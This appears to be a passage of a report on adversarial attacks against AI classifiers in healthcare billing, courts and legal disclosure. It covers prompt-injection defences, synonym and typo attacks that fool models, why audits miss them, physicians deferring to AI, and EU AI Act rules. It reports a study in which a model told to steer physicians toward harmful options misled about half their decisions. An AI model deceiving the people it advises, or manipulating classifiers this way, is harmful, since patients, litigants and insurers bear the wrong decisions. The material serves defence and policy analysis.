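The first four defences barely affected accuracy on unattacked inputs, which stayed between 214 and 220 correct answers out of 300, compared with 219 without a defence. Sending uncertain answers to a person would have meant manually checking 56 of the 216 decisions that were correct before the attack. Most of the defences that depend on the content of the comments or the model's reaction to them lost roughly half their protection once the attacker adapted. The effectiveness of the instructions and markers also varied between models. Telling the model to distrust the comments stopped 41 of 75 attacks on Jev but only 2 of 57 on another model, strands.

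The gate scored perfectly on the replayed attacks, but deleting every comment would have worked equally well. Outsiders wrote all the added text in those attacks, so the gate returned the decision the model had made before the comments arrived.

The gate also lets authorised changes take effect. In a separate test with 18 artificial records, it accepted every authorised change of facts on Jev and let no unauthorised comment through. On the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, the gate wrongly held back or escalated 45.5 percent of the authorised changes because that model was poor at telling new facts from new rules.

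### The price of ignoring outsiders

The gate also blocks outside comments that correctly point out mistakes. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer. That may be a small inconvenience for film reviews or support tickets, but in a lawsuit it could defeat the purpose of the proceedings, because courts rely on each side to find the errors in the other's case.

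When a model helps sort motions, a defendant's lawyer might point out that the claim rests on a repealed law. This comment adds no fact about the case, but it may be decisive. If the application treats the parties as outsiders, the gate holds back this correct argument along with misleading ones. If it treats them as authorised, their arguments enter the trusted decision, and the question about changed rules is the only remaining check on them. Authorising only one party would be unfair.

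The gate fits billing poorly for a different reason. The provider has the strongest motive to influence the insurer's model, and also writes the clinical note, which is the trusted record $s_0$. The gate would stop comments added later, but not a persuasive sentence in the note. In legal disclosure, the party that might want to hide an email would run the gate and decide which text to trust.

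## What this means for professionals who rely on these tools

A hospital or law firm usually judges a classifier by its accuracy on a sample of ordinary documents. Few or none of those documents have been altered, so the score is almost useless for judging how the model handles altered ones.

### Why a routine audit misses the problem

H-BERT, one of the court models that Raj and Devi attacked, labelled 81.03 percent of unaltered European cases correctly and 39.18 percent of attacked ones. Suppose a court used such a model and people altered a share $r$ of the filings. Its overall accuracy in percent would be

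$$(1-r)\times 81.03 + r\times 39.18 = 81.03 - 41.85\,r.$$

If people altered 1 percent of the filings, overall accuracy would be 80.6 percent. The table shows what happens to 10,000 filings.

| Filings | Number | Misjudged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9,900 | 1,878 | 19% |
| Altered | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,939 | 19.4% |

The model would have misjudged 1,897 filings without any alterations, so the attack adds only 42 errors. An auditor who checks 1,000 random filings would typically measure accuracy 1.2 points too high or too low by chance, which is enough to hide the 0.4-point drop the attack causes. Even an auditor who knew the clean accuracy exactly would need to check about 35,000 filings before the drop reached twice the usual chance variation.

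The 39.18 percent figure may be too low, since some synonym swaps may have changed the correct label. But a milder attack would be even harder to spot, because the overall score would fall by only 0.1 points if the true accuracy under attack were 70 percent.

A party has no reason to alter a document that the model already judges in its favour, so a real attacker would target cases where a correct decision hurts them. The attack made H-BERT mislabel about half of the cases it had previously labelled correctly, assuming the attack didn't correct any earlier mistakes.

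### What to measure instead

A buyer can ask the vendor how accurate the classifier is under a specific attack, with stated limits on how much the attacker can change and how many queries they can send. "60 percent under attack" means little without those limits. For example, the vendor could report accuracy on 200 discharge summaries when an attacker who sees the model's scores may misspell up to ten words and send up to 2,000 queries per summary. A test of that size measures accuracy to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 81 percent from 39 percent.

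Professionals then have to check the labels. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 160 of 200 documents correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 80 of those. Experienced coders read the 80 altered documents, mixed with unaltered ones, and assign the original label to 60. The other 20 no longer count as successful attacks, so accuracy under attack is 50 percent instead of 40, though even this is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

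The test should also measure the specific errors that would cost money or hide evidence. For billing, this means counting how often an attack adds a particular higher-paying code, and for disclosure, how many relevant emails fall below the cut-off after being altered. A vendor that has tested only misspellings has no basis for claims about synonyms or hidden text. A vendor that adds a defence should attack the defended model again.

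### Whether a human reviewer would catch the error

A professional who reads an adversarial example carefully and labels it before seeing the model's answer should usually be right. But reviewers often see the model's answer first, which can influence their judgment.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments testing whether physicians would notice that an AI classification was wrong. The 223 participants, who described themselves as physicians, treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug had the same effect in both groups. The participants chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

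| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

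The physicians followed the classification in both experiments, and in the second they also judged an ineffective drug to be moderately effective. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI and found that neither those attitudes nor the perceived reliability of the system predicted how often physicians gave the drug.

This may be partly because following the label kept the physicians from seeing the evidence against it. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw what happened without it in only about three. A lawyer who reads only the emails that a model ranks as relevant has a similar problem, because the lawyer never sees the relevant emails that the model missed.

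The physicians in the experiment had little to go on except the label. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, and they advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. They also recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession truthfully.

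Physicians working in their own field did no better against an AI instructed to mislead them. In the October 2026 preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician made a series of decisions with help from the same model under two conditions. In one, the researchers had told the model to steer the physician towards the correct options, and in the other, towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on both sets of options beforehand, and the physicians didn't know about the instructions.

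Physicians made the harmful choice at 2 percent of the decision points with the aligned AI and 49 percent with the misleading one. Correct choices fell from 83 to 25 percent. With the misleading AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned AI. Of the 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the misleading AI. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation, and clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

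The comparison is between a helpful adviser and a saboteur, so it doesn't show how often the same physicians would have chosen badly on their own. Some physicians may also have noticed something unusual without reporting it. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points is far too large to dismiss.

Neither experiment tested an altered document. Barrit and colleagues instructed the model directly, and Vinas and colleagues only told participants that an AI had classified the patients. A billing-code model that returns only a list of codes can't generate arguments to persuade the coder as a chatbot can, so the 49 percent figure is probably a poor estimate for that task. The result is more relevant when a physician discusses a case with a language model that has processed a file containing hidden instructions and follows them.

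Asking a model to explain its answer may not help. In a study of 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 73 percent of cases, explanations added about 3.3 points on average. But if the same effects held elsewhere, explanations would lower overall accuracy on any set of documents where the model was wrong more than 56 percent of the time, and H-BERT was wrong on 61 percent of attacked cases.

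According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes an August 2026 study of skin diagnosis, experienced physicians resisted the AI's mistakes better than others did, but they deferred to it more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Hospitals and law firms can control that order. Reviewers could label a random sample of documents before seeing the software's answers, which would also produce an audit free of the model's influence.

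### Coders, lawyers and documents that nobody reads

The participants in these experiments were physicians or medical students, and the skin study also included members of the public. The results may not apply to medical coders and lawyers, who can usually check a label against the text that determines it. This should make a wrong label easier to catch than a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar drug.

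A missing label is harder to catch. If typos remove the code for a heart bypass, as in the experiment by Raja and Tuwani, a coder who only confirms or rejects the suggested codes will see nothing wrong with the ones that remain. To notice the missing code, the coder has to read the summary and list its diagnoses independently, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

Reviewers also can't correct errors in documents they don't open. If they correct half of the errors they encounter, about 30 of the 61 misjudged filings in the earlier example remain uncorrected when they read every filing, and about 58 when they read one in ten. Choosing documents with low model confidence could catch more errors than choosing a tenth at random, but only if the attack leaves the model's confidence low. In the medical rewording tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, confidence was a poor guide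 to which answers had changed.

### Robustness under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers these attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

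The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack. Developers must declare a system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require a separate figure for altered documents. A developer might therefore declare 81 percent accuracy and omit the 39 percent under attack, unless a standard or a regulator decides that accuracy under attack is a relevant metric. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap.

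Article 15's wording about attackers may also cause trouble, because it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Litigants are entitled to file documents, and hospitals to write clinical notes. The sensible reading is that this doesn't authorise them to manipulate the system with those documents, but a lawyer could argue otherwise about a note that contains only true statements. A party that manipulates its own disclosure software isn't a third party. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the provisions and a mismatch between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

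### Which medical and judicial uses count as high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that this includes software that is itself a medical device and needs such an assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

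For courts, the list in the European Union (2024) text covers systems that help a judicial authority with research and interpretation, whether the authority or someone acting for it uses them. The table combines the European Commission's draft examples with likely answers for some other tools.

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | High-risk |
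| Suggesting billing codes for a hospital | Probably not high-risk, since the purpose is administrative |
| Drafting a judgment from the facts and the law | High-risk |
| Selecting precedents for a judge by analysing the facts | High-risk |
| Sorting incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Sorting claims and recommending whether they are admissible | High-risk, even if court staff review the recommendation |
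| Searching case evidence for a judge without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
| Predicting rulings for a law firm's own use | Probably outside the entry on courts |

The US court model that Raj and Devi attacked sorts cases by subject, much like the exempt claim sorter, so it would probably be exempt too. The European model they attacked would probably be high-risk if a judge used it to help decide whether a state had violated the human rights convention. Both were easy to mislead, so the category reflects the possible consequences of an error rather than how easily someone can cause one.

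The Act's treatment of insurance is less clear. The law firm Cooley includes insurance among the areas with high-risk systems, but whether the Act covers a model that screens claims depends on the model's exact purpose. The draft guidelines can't settle such questions because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

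### Postponed dates and older systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to delay them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including judicial ones, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were unfinished, so companies would have had to prove compliance before they knew how regulators would measure it.

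A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged older diagnostic model without Article 15 ever applying to it.

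The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Medical devices stay in the high-risk category, and Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says the AI Act and medical device law both apply to them.

Organisations that provide or use AI systems, including classifiers of every kind, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. It would make sense for a coding department or a disclosure team to teach staff that a document can look normal and still cause the software to misclassify it.

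### US medical software and documents from an opponent

Since 2016, the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded software for a health facility's administrative work, including claims and billing, from its definition of a medical device. Billing-code tools are therefore generally exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, though the rules do cover some software that supports diagnosis. The same statute requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

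Lawyers need practical rules for files they receive from the other side. Smith, a London solicitor, argues that the opposing solicitor, not the judge, is the person most likely to run a hostile document through AI software. Hostile text can arrive in pleadings, witness statements, expert reports and ordinary correspondence. It can also come from a lawyer's own client, and the lawyer may unknowingly pass it on.

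He recommends asking vendors exactly how their software treats text from third parties, considering where each document came from, and never relying on an AI summary without checking the document itself. A disclosure team could also search the whole collection for instructions addressed to software. Vendors told him they treat uploaded files as untrusted but admitted that no system can certify a document as free of hidden instructions.

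This is one practitioner's advice on prompt injection, not a professional rule on every kind of attack. Searching for instructions won't find an email with a misspelled keyword. Checking a summary against the original document is good protection, but it doesn't help with an email that the software ranked too low for anyone to read.

### Is any of this likely to matter in practice?

A sceptic can fairly object that a dishonest provider doesn't need adversarial examples. It can record a more serious diagnosis, which would mislead both the insurer's model and a human reviewer and still work after the vendor replaced the model. The law already punishes fraud, and the courts in Connecticut and Brazil punished hidden instructions that had no effect. Few attacks on real systems are on record.

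The audit example also supports the sceptic. The altered filings added 42 errors to about 1,900 that the model would have made anyway. A court with limited money might do more good by improving the model's accuracy on ordinary cases.

But those 42 errors, unlike ordinary ones, would consistently favour the person who writes the document, and they would fall in cases that person had picked. A false diagnosis can also conflict with blood tests, prescriptions or the patient's account, whereas calling back pain "lumbago" conflicts with none of these, and a typo looks like the result of haste. An investigator would have to prove why someone chose the wording.

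The attacker's expected gain per document can be written as

$$V = pg - c - qF,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the change works, $g$ the payment it brings, $c$ its cost, $q$ the chance of punishment and $F$ the penalty. With invented numbers, suppose that $g$ is \$500 and $F$ is \$50,000. A false diagnosis might work 90 percent of the time and lead to punishment 2 percent of the time, for an expected loss of \$550. A rewording that costs 7 cents, works 5 percent of the time and leads to punishment once in 10,000 cases has an expected gain of about \$20. Over 100,000 claims, this comes to roughly \$2 million.

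If the rewording's success rate, $p$, were only 1 percent, the profit would disappear. The dispute therefore depends heavily on $p$ for an attacker who wants one particular code and gets a single try. The clinical experiments didn't measure this, because none of them targeted a particular billing code.

Repetition also makes deliberate rewording harder to deny. One odd synonym in one note could be an accident, but an insurer can search for the same synonym across thousands of claims from one billing office. Records of the classifier queries used to find that synonym would be even stronger evidence of intent. An attacker could vary the wording to avoid creating a pattern, but this would take more testing and probably succeed less often.

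The small number of known cases is weak evidence for either side. The hidden instructions in Connecticut and Brazil were crude and easy to detect. A well-chosen synonym would be much harder to notice, and insurers and courts that check only average accuracy would probably miss it.
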